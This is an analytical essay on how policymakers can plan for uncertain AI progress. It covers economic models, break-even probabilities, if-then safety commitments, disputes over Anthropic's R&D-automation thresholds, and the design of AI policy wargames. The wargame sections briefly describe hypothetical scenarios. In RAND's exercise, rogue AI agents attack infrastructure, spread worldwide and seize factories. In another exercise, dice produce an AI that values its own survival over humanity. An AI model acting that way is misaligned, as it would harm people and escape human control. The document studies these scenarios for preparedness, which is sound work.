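AI researchers need chips for their experiments. If the number of researchers rises tenfold while the computing power for experiments stays the same, research might go 1.8 or 4.3 times as fast. The speed also depends on the elasticity here, meaning how well thinking can replace experiments.

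### Policies that change the model

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. This is known as the Lucas critique. In the 1960s, for instance, data from several countries showed that unemployment was low when inflation was high, and some economists inferred that governments could lower unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. But when workers and firms come to expect inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the gain in jobs fades. In the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

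The unemployment example has the same weakness. Suppose economists estimated the share of displaced workers who find no new job, 0.2, using data from years when such workers got six months of benefits. The government then considers paying two years' income to anyone who loses a job to AI. Some people would wait longer for a good offer, and companies might feel freer to dismiss staff. If the share rose to 0.3, 15% automation would add 4.5 percentage points to unemployment instead of the model's 3. Trying more levels of automation wouldn't reveal the error, because every run uses the same 0.2.

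Economists usually respond by modelling people's aims and letting their behaviour follow. GATE does this for investment. If a user taxes hardware or caps the size of training runs, the planner chooses a new plan. But the same part of the model produced the $25 trillion. Benzell would rather let users set the saving rate themselves, partly because governments can change how much a country saves by running deficits. A rate set by the user could at least match what people do now, but it wouldn't respond to a new policy unless the user changed it. I would want to see a policy tested both ways before relying on either.

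Much else in GATE stays the same whatever the government does. According to *GATE*, economic incentives can affect how soon AI takes over a task, but not the order in which it takes over tasks. If a law made AI expensive to use in medicine, developers might work on automating accounting instead, and GATE would not capture that shift.

### Direction, thresholds and size

Modellers can reply that these models shouldn't be used for exact figures. A planner may only need to know whether wages will rise or fall, or roughly when they will change direction, and a model with the wrong elasticity can still get this right.

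Korinek and Suh have a good example. Let L be the number of workers and K the amount of capital, in units that each do as much of an automated task as one worker. When machines can do a fraction Φ (phi) of tasks, each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ) workers. Labour is scarcer than capital, and earns more, as long as K/Φ is the larger of the two. The advantage disappears when they are equal, at

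Φ = K/(K + L).

With ten units of capital for each worker, that happens when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or 91%. The elasticity doesn't appear in the formula. It does affect what happens on the way there:

| Elasticity | Highest wage, compared with no automation | Share of tasks automated at that point | Wage at 91% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.8 times | 82% | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 4.7 times | 70% | 1 times |

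An official who didn't know the right elasticity would still learn that wages rise for a long time, then fall steeply, and that the fall is over by 91%. That threshold rises if people save more, to 95% at twenty units of capital per worker. But Korinek and Suh also prove that, for a broad class of saving preferences, output and wages stay between the path they would take if capital never grew and the path they would take if it adjusted instantly. In their basic model, wages collapse once machines can do everything, regardless of how people save.

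These results deserve more trust than the 23%, but they depend on the structure of the model. Even whether wages rise or fall depends on what the modeler includes. When Korinek and Suh add scarce minerals, growth stalls and the outlook for wages worsens. When they let machines do research, the returns to every input rise, including wages. And if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judges and priests, wages can keep rising even after machines could do all the work.

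Golub has a similar concern about GATE, which holds the elasticity constant. AI systems that now make experienced professionals more productive by doing routine work for them might later supervise or replace them. He warns that many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if the elasticity changes over time or differs widely across the economy. His warning directly conflicts with Epoch's advice to trust the patterns over the numbers.

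I think the prediction that widespread automation would raise growth is fairly safe, since it holds under all three of Epoch's brakes and Potlogea and Ho's critics include people who think the model understates growth as well as people who think it overstates it. AI researchers, for instance, complain that it leaves out AI's contribution to productivity in general. The size of the increase and the effect on wages are far less certain. A retraining programme depends mostly on wages and jobs, so it relies on the weaker part of the evidence.

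### Checking the models against events

GATE's simulation starts in 2025, so analysts can already begin an *ex post* test like the one the National Research Council ran on its welfare model. They would replace the planner's $25 trillion with what companies actually spent in 2025 and 2026, and see what the rest of the model gives for computing power, algorithms and output. They can also check GATE's assumed initial rates of improvement, 27.5% a year for chips per dollar and 70% for software, against what has happened since. If the model got output right once it had the true investment, its error would lie mainly in the planner. If it still projected a global boom that had not happened, something would be wrong with the automation step or the production function. *GATE* calls for comparisons of past performance across models and says that the field has too few.

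Even a good result would prove less than it seems to, because nobody directly measures the share of tasks that AI can do. Epoch inferred its starting figure of 10% from the share of world output spent on computing and from a study of how automation had changed work since 1987. Early data also can't rule out very different futures. In the option for doubtful investors, automation follows the same path in every case until it levels off in some of them, for example at 30%. Models with and without that ceiling would fit the evidence equally well until automation reached 30%.

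Large changes in single industries would be more informative. When AI lets a software company write ten times as much code, researchers can measure how much more finished software it delivers. Delivering 1.8 times as much would point to a low elasticity, and 4.3 times as much to a high one, at least in that industry. National statistics might take years to show any difference. Market prices could help sooner. The GATE model has no wages or interest rates, but *GATE* suggests that a version with markets could be checked against them early, because prices reflect what people expect.

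Officials who can't wait for this evidence can give several models the same path of automation and compare which policy does best in each. Any differences would then come from the models. If scalable retraining did best in all of them, officials could choose it without settling the elasticity. If it did best in some and the full programme did best in others, they would have to decide how much to trust each model.

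## When a decision needs probabilities

Officials don't always need to know how likely rapid AI progress is, or which economic model to trust. If two contractors offer the same retraining centres and one charges less, the cheaper offer is better in every scenario. Governments can delay other policies until a trigger occurs, as long as that leaves enough time to act. The hard cases are expensive commitments that a government has to make early and that help in only some scenarios.

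Few real policies are best in every scenario. Sarma and colleagues list systems for tracking AI capabilities and forums for international coordination as investments worth making whatever happens. But both cost money, and a government would be slightly better off without them if AI progress stalled. They are worth making because even a small chance of rapid progress justifies the cost.

### Break-even probabilities

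The break-even probability of a scenario is the probability at which two policies have the same expected loss. To find it for the retraining policies, leave out moderate progress for now and let p be the chance of rapid progress, so that slow progress has a chance of 1 − p. The expected losses, in billions of dollars, are:

- waiting: 150p
- scalable capacity: 10(1 − p) + 60p = 10 + 50p
- full programme: 40(1 − p) + 45p = 40 + 5p

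Waiting and scalable capacity are equal when 150p = 10 + 50p, which gives p = 10%. Scalable capacity and the full programme are equal when 45p = 30, or p ≈ 67%.

| Chance of rapid progress | Policy with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Wait |
| 10% to 67% | Build scalable capacity |
| Above 67% | Full programme |

Officials only need to know which of these ranges the probability lies in. If one says 20% and another says 60%, they disagree a great deal about AI, but both should vote for scalable capacity. Officials on either side of a boundary would choose differently, but the wrong choice there adds little expected loss. At 9%, for example, choosing scalable capacity instead of waiting raises the expected loss from 13.5 to 14.5. Under minimax regret, a mistake about whether a scenario meets the cut-off for inclusion can add a much larger loss.

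Including the moderate scenario again makes the choice easier. If that scenario has a 47.4% probability, the economists' average, scalable capacity beats waiting once rapid progress is more than about 0.5% likely. For the full programme to be the best choice, rapid progress would have to be 56% likely, which is impossible because the moderate scenario leaves only 52.6% for the other scenarios. The economists gave rapid progress 14%. Even with the illustrative weights for late 2026, which give rapid progress 40%, scalable capacity has the lowest expected loss, at 35, compared with 42 for the full programme and 75 for waiting.

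These ranges depend on how accurately the losses are estimated. Sarma and colleagues warn that the losses from acting too early are easy to undercount, since nobody can list the research that a badly designed rule discouraged. If scalable capacity had a hidden loss of 10 in every scenario, the two-scenario range in which it is best would shrink from 10–67% to 20–44%. An official who was sure of a 15% chance of rapid progress would have to change policy without having learned anything new about AI.

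### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment specifies a capability and the safeguard it will trigger, without predicting when the capability will arrive. AI developers have adopted such commitments voluntarily, although Mengesha and colleagues note that their original proponent intended them for states. The commitments are attractive because everyone settles who will act, and how, before the emergency.

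NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* gives two examples from 2025. If tests showed that a model could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic would add security protections before releasing it. Anthropic would respond similarly if a model could fully automate the job of one of its entry-level researchers.

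That May, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the company's AI Safety Level 3 protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Nobody had needed to forecast when this would happen. Anthropic had also promised to hold back any model that was too risky until the safeguards were ready, so it could postpone dangers that begin with a release. A government can't postpone unemployment in the same way, and delaying a release doesn't stop a model that is already speeding up research inside the company.

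Sarma and colleagues would match the trigger to the policy. Security measures should depend on what a model can do in tests, because a model that can help to design a pathogen is dangerous from the day it exists. Policies on jobs can depend on layoffs, wages and productivity. But Sarma and colleagues would have officials use triggers to re-examine their assumptions, and they advise against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. Earlier milestones passed without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people disputed what each one meant.

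Supporters of if-then commitments can take the same history as a reason to bind officials more tightly, since a promise to reassess may lead to nothing. But developers' commitments haven't been very binding. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. Obsolete reports that when Claude Opus 4 came out, the policy had general thresholds for Level 4 but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls a later version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time.

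### When the trigger comes too late

Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build and the trigger comes 6 months before the harm. If work starts at the trigger, the safeguard will be ready 12 months too late. Officials can calculate this delay without knowing whether the trigger will come in 2027 or 2032, but they do need to forecast the interval between the trigger and the harm.

They also have to allow for the time it takes to confirm the trigger has happened. Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* how METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, finding out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) An 11-week check would lengthen the gap in the example to about 14 and a half months.

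A government could choose an earlier trigger, but this would produce more false alarms. It could also do the first 12 months of work in advance, which would cost money even if the trigger never came. If the early work costs 4 and being caught without the safeguard costs 40, the early work is worth paying for when the chance of being caught is above 10%. That chance is the probability that the trigger ever comes, times the probability that the harm follows within 18 months. If those probabilities are 50% and 60%, the chance is 30%, and the government should start now. The date still hardly matters, but the government is now committing early to work that pays off in only some futures.

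Retraining has this problem too. Sarma and colleagues point out that extra places, and the money for better unemployment insurance, take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that starts only after mass layoffs will be too late to help many of the people who lose their jobs. In the earlier example, adding a trigger to scalable capacity changed its losses to 12 under slow progress and 50 under rapid progress. The full programme is then the better choice only if rapid progress is more than 85% likely, up from 67% without the trigger. A timely trigger therefore makes the forecast less important. But if the trigger came too late to help, the loss under rapid progress would be 62, slightly more than with no trigger.

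Commentators disagree widely about how soon AI will improve itself. A simple extrapolation in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback from better AI to further improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam still expects very fast progress and grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. If thezvi's extrapolation is right, a safeguard that takes 18 months and is started today will be too late for that milestone. If Naam's figures are right, there is probably time to finish it.

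An estimate of the interval based on past progress also goes out of date when progress speeds up. If the harm depends on further gains in capability, twelve months of warning at the old pace become six at double the pace. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that Anthropic now improves its AI about twice as fast as a year ago, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The warning would be about nine months at the low end of that range and four at the high end.

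### Has AI automated half of AI research?

One trigger Sarma and colleagues proposed in 2026 was AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. The nearest published figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means level AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction.

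Whether Anthropic has passed RAND's trigger depends on which level counts as substantial automation:

| Lowest level that counts | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| AL3: AI collaborates | Over 90% | Yes |
| AL4: AI leads | 26% | No |
| AL5: AI works alone | None | No |

AL4 seems closest to the ordinary meaning of "substantially automated", but an official could reasonably argue for AL3. RAND's trigger also covers AI research in general, while Anthropic measured only its own work and may be well ahead of other companies. Sarma and colleagues don't specify whether to count tasks, hours or the importance of the work. Anthropic built its figure from Slack messages and other internal records, using ratings by its own models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using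 AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that companies have no standard method.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a different measure, the share of research tasks that agents complete. It estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs and 25% of the work of writing code to run finished models. A threshold of 50% would be nearly met on the shorter tasks, already passed for monitoring, and far off for writing that code.

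If Anthropic's AL4 share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass 50% in about February 2027. Two measurements can't establish that trend, but they are enough to worry an agency that needs 18 months to prepare and plans to start when the share reaches 50%.

The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI did its 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). METR's estimate of the actual increase is higher because AI also helps with work that people lead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of the acceleration comes from AI as an assistant. Staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, so a threshold based on their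 estimates would give a very different answer.

METR had criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys before. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. A trigger set at full automation could therefore take effect long after the danger had begun.

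### The dispute over Anthropic's own threshold

Rodriguez describes Anthropic's current threshold as the point when AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The company has to start this work before it reaches the threshold, so it still needs to forecast when it will get there.

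Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, METR reported that Anthropic's scores on AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but cautioned that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

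Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

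More data alone won't settle this, because the two estimates measure different things. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared the growth in test scores with their earlier growth, which already included some help from AI. It also matters whether the threshold covers the whole acceleration or only AI's part in it. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. Timing matters too, since Anthropic could have been right in August and still have crossed the threshold by October.

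Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version of METR's report. McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means other governments and companies have to rely on METR's judgement. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over whether somebody has crossed a threshold can block a coordinated response.

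### How sure officials need to be

Officials can often act before anyone resolves such a dispute, because break-even probabilities also apply to the question of whether a threshold has been crossed. Treat METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as a 95% interval, centred on 2 and symmetrical in ratios. The chance that Anthropic's progress has at least doubled is then about 50%. If AI supplied exactly 80% of the extra speed, the chance that AI alone has doubled it is about 30%. (The calculation ignores the difference in baselines, so it is only a rough guide.)

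Suppose better monitoring produces a net loss of 10 if Anthropic is still below the threshold and a net gain of 90 if it is above. Its break-even probability is 10%, so it is worth having on either reading. A long halt to research has a break-even probability of 67%, so this evidence alone doesn't justify it on either reading. The disagreement over what the threshold means matters only for measures with a break-even probability between about 30% and 50%.

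For those measures, the parties would have to agree in advance on the baseline, whether to count only AI's contribution, and who gets to see the evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for the extent of automation and its effects, including whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety research. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, which would help with the checking if the evaluators could publish enough of their findings.

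A labour ministry would need different evidence to decide when to expand its retraining centres. It should track layoffs and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs, and compare how fast those figures are changing with how long it needs to hire instructors. Even a confirmed doubling of research speed at Anthropic wouldn't show how many office workers are about to lose their jobs, or how soon.

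## How AI policy exercises set their inputs

In a scenario exercise, officials can practise decisions like these before real evidence arrives, using evidence the organisers supply. The organisers decide how capable AI is at the start, how much time passes in each round, which events interrupt the players and what each action achieves. The players also bring their own beliefs about AI. Assumptions about the drivers can enter at any of these five points, so an exercise that avoids forecasting at one may still depend on a forecast at another.

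### Four designs

In 2018, researchers began developing Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes its main features. Two teams play governments, such as China and the United States, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team picks two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, without seeing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out what happens. The designers want players to explore plausible futures and learn about catastrophic risks from AI. A session takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

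The AI Futures Project based its tabletop exercise on its story *AI 2027*. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls a session with about a dozen people with experience in areas such as AI and national security. One played the American president, another played everybody who works on AI safety, and Adler played the AI. They hoped to learn how to handle very rapid AI development if it happens.

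RAND's Infinite Potential series puts players into a crisis on the way to AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour meetings of 10 to 16 people. In the four runs it reports, everyone played a senior official advising the president, although about two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Girven, who works on the series, says it ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year and that its goal is "not prediction but preparedness".

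*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes five possible worlds, from Slow Burn to Take-Off. Civil servants test their policies against them, without rounds or roles. The office says the scenarios are "not predictions" and wants departments to use them as a shared baseline.

The four designs leave different things open:

| Exercise | What the organisers fix | What players can change | Likelihoods |
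|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | The teams, the order in which technologies become available, the rules for research | Research priorities, policies, international agreements | None for whole futures; dice decided research in an early version |
| AI Futures Project | The pace of AI progress | What governments, companies and the AI do about it | Dice set the AI's values; the pace comes from a published forecast |
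| RAND, Robot Insurgency | Both stages of the crisis, with the rest of the world as it is today | Only their advice to the president | None |
| UK 2030 scenarios | Five complete worlds | The policy that they bring to test | None |

### Starting dates and clocks

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried it out, have spread around the world and are taking control of factories. RAND set the story 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that technology and politics had changed little by then. (Smith and colleagues also date it to late 2025 or early 2026, at most about a year after the first runs.)

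Players therefore face much more capable attackers while their own defences are no better than today's. This is a strong assumption about AI progress, although RAND does not forecast that progress. The assumption is reasonable for finding weak points in present defences, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how much damage such an attack would do, because the defenders would probably have better AI too.

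Starting points also go out of date. The Government Office for Science developed its first set of scenarios in 2023 and published it in 2025. It replaced the set in June 2026 because AI capabilities, investment and use had all increased so much. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of five scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, used material up to April 2025. In one scenario, Plateau, models in 2026 still fumble basic reasoning tasks. By September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. An organiser could still run an exercise about a plateau, since progress might yet stall, but it would have to start from a much higher level of AI capability.

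Exercises also choose a time scale, which has less obvious effects. In *Intelligence Rising*, each turn covers two years, according to a page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped create the game. In Adler's session, each 30-minute round represented a few months. The entire simulated crisis in RAND's exercise lasts a week.

A law that takes 18 months to pass fits inside a single turn of Intelligence Rising. In the AI Futures exercise, where each round covers three months, it takes six rounds, or three hours of play, and the AI gets more capable in every round. RAND's players can't pass it at all. People who played all three games might form different opinions of legislation only because the games cover different lengths of time. Intelligence Rising's limit of two policy actions per turn has a similar effect. Since its turns last two years, a government can take an average of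 one new action a year, which is an assumption about how much governments can attend to at once.

The organisers of Adler's exercise openly fixed the pace of progress, so that AI became superhuman by the end of 2027, as in *AI 2027*, whatever the players did. The story's own authors gave later median dates, so the exercise works best as a conditional simulation of what people might do if AI progressed that fast. Players could easily leave thinking that they had rehearsed the expected future, much as climate researchers came to treat the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 as business as usual.

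The format doesn't require that pace, and someone could write an opening with slower progress. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes running the exercise once unchanged, then writing a new opening about animal welfare, based on what it calls an amateur forecast.

In Intelligence Rising, the pace of AI progress depends partly on how much the teams invest in research, so two sessions can reach the same technology years apart. But CSER describes play as continuing until transformative AI emerges, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole economy and the balance of power, so slow progress only makes the game longer. A planner who saw only the results might conclude that transformative AI is inevitable. The same could happen with the GATE model, which gave Benzell fast growth even on its most pessimistic settings.

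### Dice, facilitators and fixed events

Someone also has to decide whether an action works. In an early version of Intelligence Rising, described by Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, teams rolled one die for each unit of talent they had put into a research project. Suppose, for illustration, that a project succeeds if any die shows a six. A team with three dice has a chance of

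1 − (5/6)³ ≈ 42%

each turn. With two-year turns, a breakthrough takes 4.7 years on average. If a five also counts as a success, the chance rises to 70% and the average falls to 2.8 years. A designer might make that change just to liven up a slow afternoon, and AI research in the game would then go about two-thirds faster.

Before the designers added these rules, the facilitator decided everything, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a population kept mostly content by a universal basic income, and newspaper reports that somebody had built AGI. The facilitator chose the unemployment figure, although the decimal point makes it look calculated. As a check on such rulings, players used the discussion after each game to record any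 disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions.

A referee's assumptions can also end up reported as findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for patterns in 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Axios quotes their conclusion that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms". But the game starts players in race-like conditions, so this result is partly an input. Firms in the games also often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. This finding is more interesting because the behaviour looks like the players' own choice. Even so, the evidence comes from the recollections of three senior facilitators, and facilitators had decided what the players' actions achieved.

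RAND avoids the problem by having no referee. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that short "decision games" often don't need one, because the players' decisions are only for discussion and don't affect the story. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the AI agents spread across the world even if the players order a shutdown in the first turn. This amounts to assuming that nothing the government does in the first week would stop them. Because the second turn is nearly the same for every group (the researchers made small changes between runs), RAND can compare how groups respond to it. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, no two groups are in the same situation after the first turn.

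### What the players already believe

When organisers leave a driver unspecified, players make their own assumptions about it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of an exercise in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help. Players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had to act, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

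RAND's other scenarios produced similar splits. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, whose advice on AI-designed viruses depended partly on whether they thought AI merely strengthened existing biological threats or changed them completely. In Robot Insurgency, the response depended on who had launched the attack. Players who suspected China considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks, and the government could hardly do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

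RAND counts these disagreements among its main results, with good reason. The exercises are meant to find the judgements that decisions depend on, and players would have had no reason to argue about how much time they had if the briefing had told them. An official who reads the Two Moonshots findings knows which forecast to ask for. But the findings can't show what officials would do if progress were fast, because a player who recommended an aggressive response might have expected fast progress or might have been hawkish about China however fast progress was.

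Players in the AI Futures exercise can't use their own view of the pace of AI progress. Dice determine the AI's goals, which players don't know in advance. In Adler's session, the dice produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Whoever wrote the dice table had to choose the odds of that result. If two of the six faces gave a well-behaved AI, for example, the table would amount to a forecast that developers have a one-in-three chance of getting its values right. Organisers could avoid choosing odds by holding one session for each kind of AI and reporting the results separately.

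Users' beliefs also affect which of the five British scenarios they use. A civil servant who finds the Take-Off scenario absurd, for example, may test a policy only against the other four. The Government Office for Science built the scenarios from six critical uncertainties, including capability, access, safety and adoption. Even with only two values for each, there would be 2⁶, or 64, combinations, so its staff had to choose which five to write up. The five seem to cover a lot, since Mengesha and colleagues found that every crisis in their library of AI crises could occur in at least two of them. The office gives no probabilities for the scenarios, but one of its key findings is a forecast that AI capability will rise.

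### Language models in the room

Some organisers now let AI fill several of these roles. In a game by Contrary Research, five teams compete in a world inspired by *AI 2027*, while an AI game master reads their decisions, narrates the results and creates new crises. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same decisions could lead to a different world on a second run, even though the rules specify no dice and no luck. The game master's assumptions about how governments behave also come from its training, which neither the players nor the organisers can inspect.

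*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a more flexible system. Language models can play allies or adversaries, invent events and evaluate outcomes, so three of the five points where assumptions enter may be inside the software. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a test in which AI played only the adversary. In November 2025, NATO defence attachés faced it in an imaginary Arctic crisis so that the institute could find out whether such a system could credibly simulate a state's behaviour. The institute defines an AI adversary as including a model of the state's aims, institutions and thresholds for escalation. The thresholds need particular care, because a designer who sets them low will see more escalation. An AI adversary can also seem credible to experienced officers and still behave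 differently from the real government.

One large advantage of AI referees is that organisers can rerun them. They can give the AI the same decisions a hundred times and see how much the results vary, whereas a human facilitator would remember the first ruling. If an agreement with China held in 95 of those runs, the players would know that it hadn't depended on one lucky ruling, though all the runs would share whatever the model gets wrong about China.

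### Rewriting the robot crisis

Sarma and colleagues advise organising forecasts around conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under different levels of investment. "Alternative conditions" games suit this approach. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that players in these games face different conditions so that researchers can see how each affects their decisions.

Robot Insurgency would be fairly easy to convert, because RAND already holds most of it constant. No plausible speed of AI progress makes much difference within a week, so the question has to change to what the government should build after the attack in case somebody repeats it. The numbers below are invented.

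1. **State the opening as given.** AI agents carried out the Los Angeles attack, and the government has contained them. AI systems that anyone can download aren't yet capable of a similar attack. The briefing describes today's defences and doesn't discuss how likely any of this is.
2. **Ask for one decision.** The government can afford one of three measures, all of which RAND's players wanted in some form. A team that can analyse hostile AI quickly takes 3 months to set up. Fitting shutdown switches to robots and vehicles takes 12 months. Manual backups for water and power take 24.
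3. **Vary only the speed of progress.** AI capability has to double three times before downloadable systems can repeat the attack. In the slow version it doubles every 12 months, in the middle version every 6, and in the fast version every 3. The government therefore has 36, 18 or 9 months.
4. **Write the referee's rule down beforehand.** A measure works if it is ready before others can repeat the attack. The rule is the same at every speed.
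5. **Separate the players' beliefs from the condition.** Players privately write down how fast they expect AI to progress, then accept the speed in their briefing. The organisers assign them to groups at random, and each group plays only one version, since nobody who has seen the fast version can forget it.
6. **Report the results as if-then statements.**

The referee's rule already gives some of those statements:

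| Capability doubles every | Months until others can repeat the attack | Analysis team | Shutdown switches | Manual backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 36 | In time | In time | In time |
| 6 months | 18 | In time | In time | Too late |
| 3 months | 9 | In time | Too late | Too late |

For example, if capability doubles every 6 months, shutdown switches ordered immediately will be ready 6 months early and manual backups 6 months late. Someone who thinks 3-month doubling is absurd can ignore the bottom row and still accept this result.

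The played sessions also produce findings about how people behave. Organisers might report that when officials are told they have 9 months, three groups out of four still choose the switches. This would mean that officials tend to pick a measure that can't be ready in time. The players' private forecasts would help to explain why. If most of the players who chose the switches had expected slow progress, they had probably never accepted the 9-month condition in their briefing.

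Four groups at each speed would make 12 sessions, only slightly more than RAND ran for Viral Uplift. That few sessions could reveal a very strong pattern, but a difference between three of four groups and two of four could easily be chance.

### The reactions that somebody still has to forecast

The rewritten exercise still contains forecasts, even though it doesn't assign a probability to each speed. Engineers have to estimate how long the shutdown switches will take, and somebody has to judge how far downloadable systems lag behind the rogue agents. Experts can check both estimates against similar projects and existing models, but how other people would react is much harder to estimate.

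If the United States asks China to help stop the agents' code from spreading, China's answer can matter about as much as the speed of AI progress. If China agrees, other people have to build such agents from scratch, which takes five doublings of capability instead of three. The government then has 15 months instead of 9 in the fast version, which is enough to get the switches ready, and 30 months instead of 18 in the middle version, which is enough for the manual backups.

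The organisers could make Chinese help another condition and run every version with and without it, which turns three versions into six. Robot manufacturers might obey an order to install switches or fight it in court, which makes 12, and allies might join in or refuse, which makes 24. With four groups for each version, the exercise would need 96 sessions, almost twice as many as Girven counted for all nine RAND scenarios. At some point the organisers have to stop adding conditions and let a person or a program decide how everybody else reacts.

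People playing the other side may predict its decisions better than a facilitator working alone. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which both experts and novices predicted decisions in a conflict very poorly when researchers only asked them to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups that acted out the conflict were much more accurate. Role-players still need to know the role, though, and Avin and colleagues found that many players had at least some idea of what an American president can do and cares about, but fewer had a similar understanding of technology executives and the heads of AI laboratories. An AI exercise depends heavily on what those people would do.

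Reactions can also change with the speed of progress, so "keep the referee's rules constant" is ambiguous. China might share information if it has three years to catch up, but refuse if its leaders think the next nine months will decide who leads in AI. If the referee gives China the same response at every speed, the results are easy to compare, but the fast version may be unrealistic. The referee can instead keep the reasoning constant, for instance by ruling that China shares information whenever it fears another attack more than it fears falling behind. China's response can then vary with speed, but the rule is a forecast about the Chinese leadership, and the organisers should publish it with the results.

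In the slow version, all three measures are ready in time even without Chinese help. Officials who are confident that progress will be slow can therefore choose among them based on cost and usefulness, without predicting what China would do.

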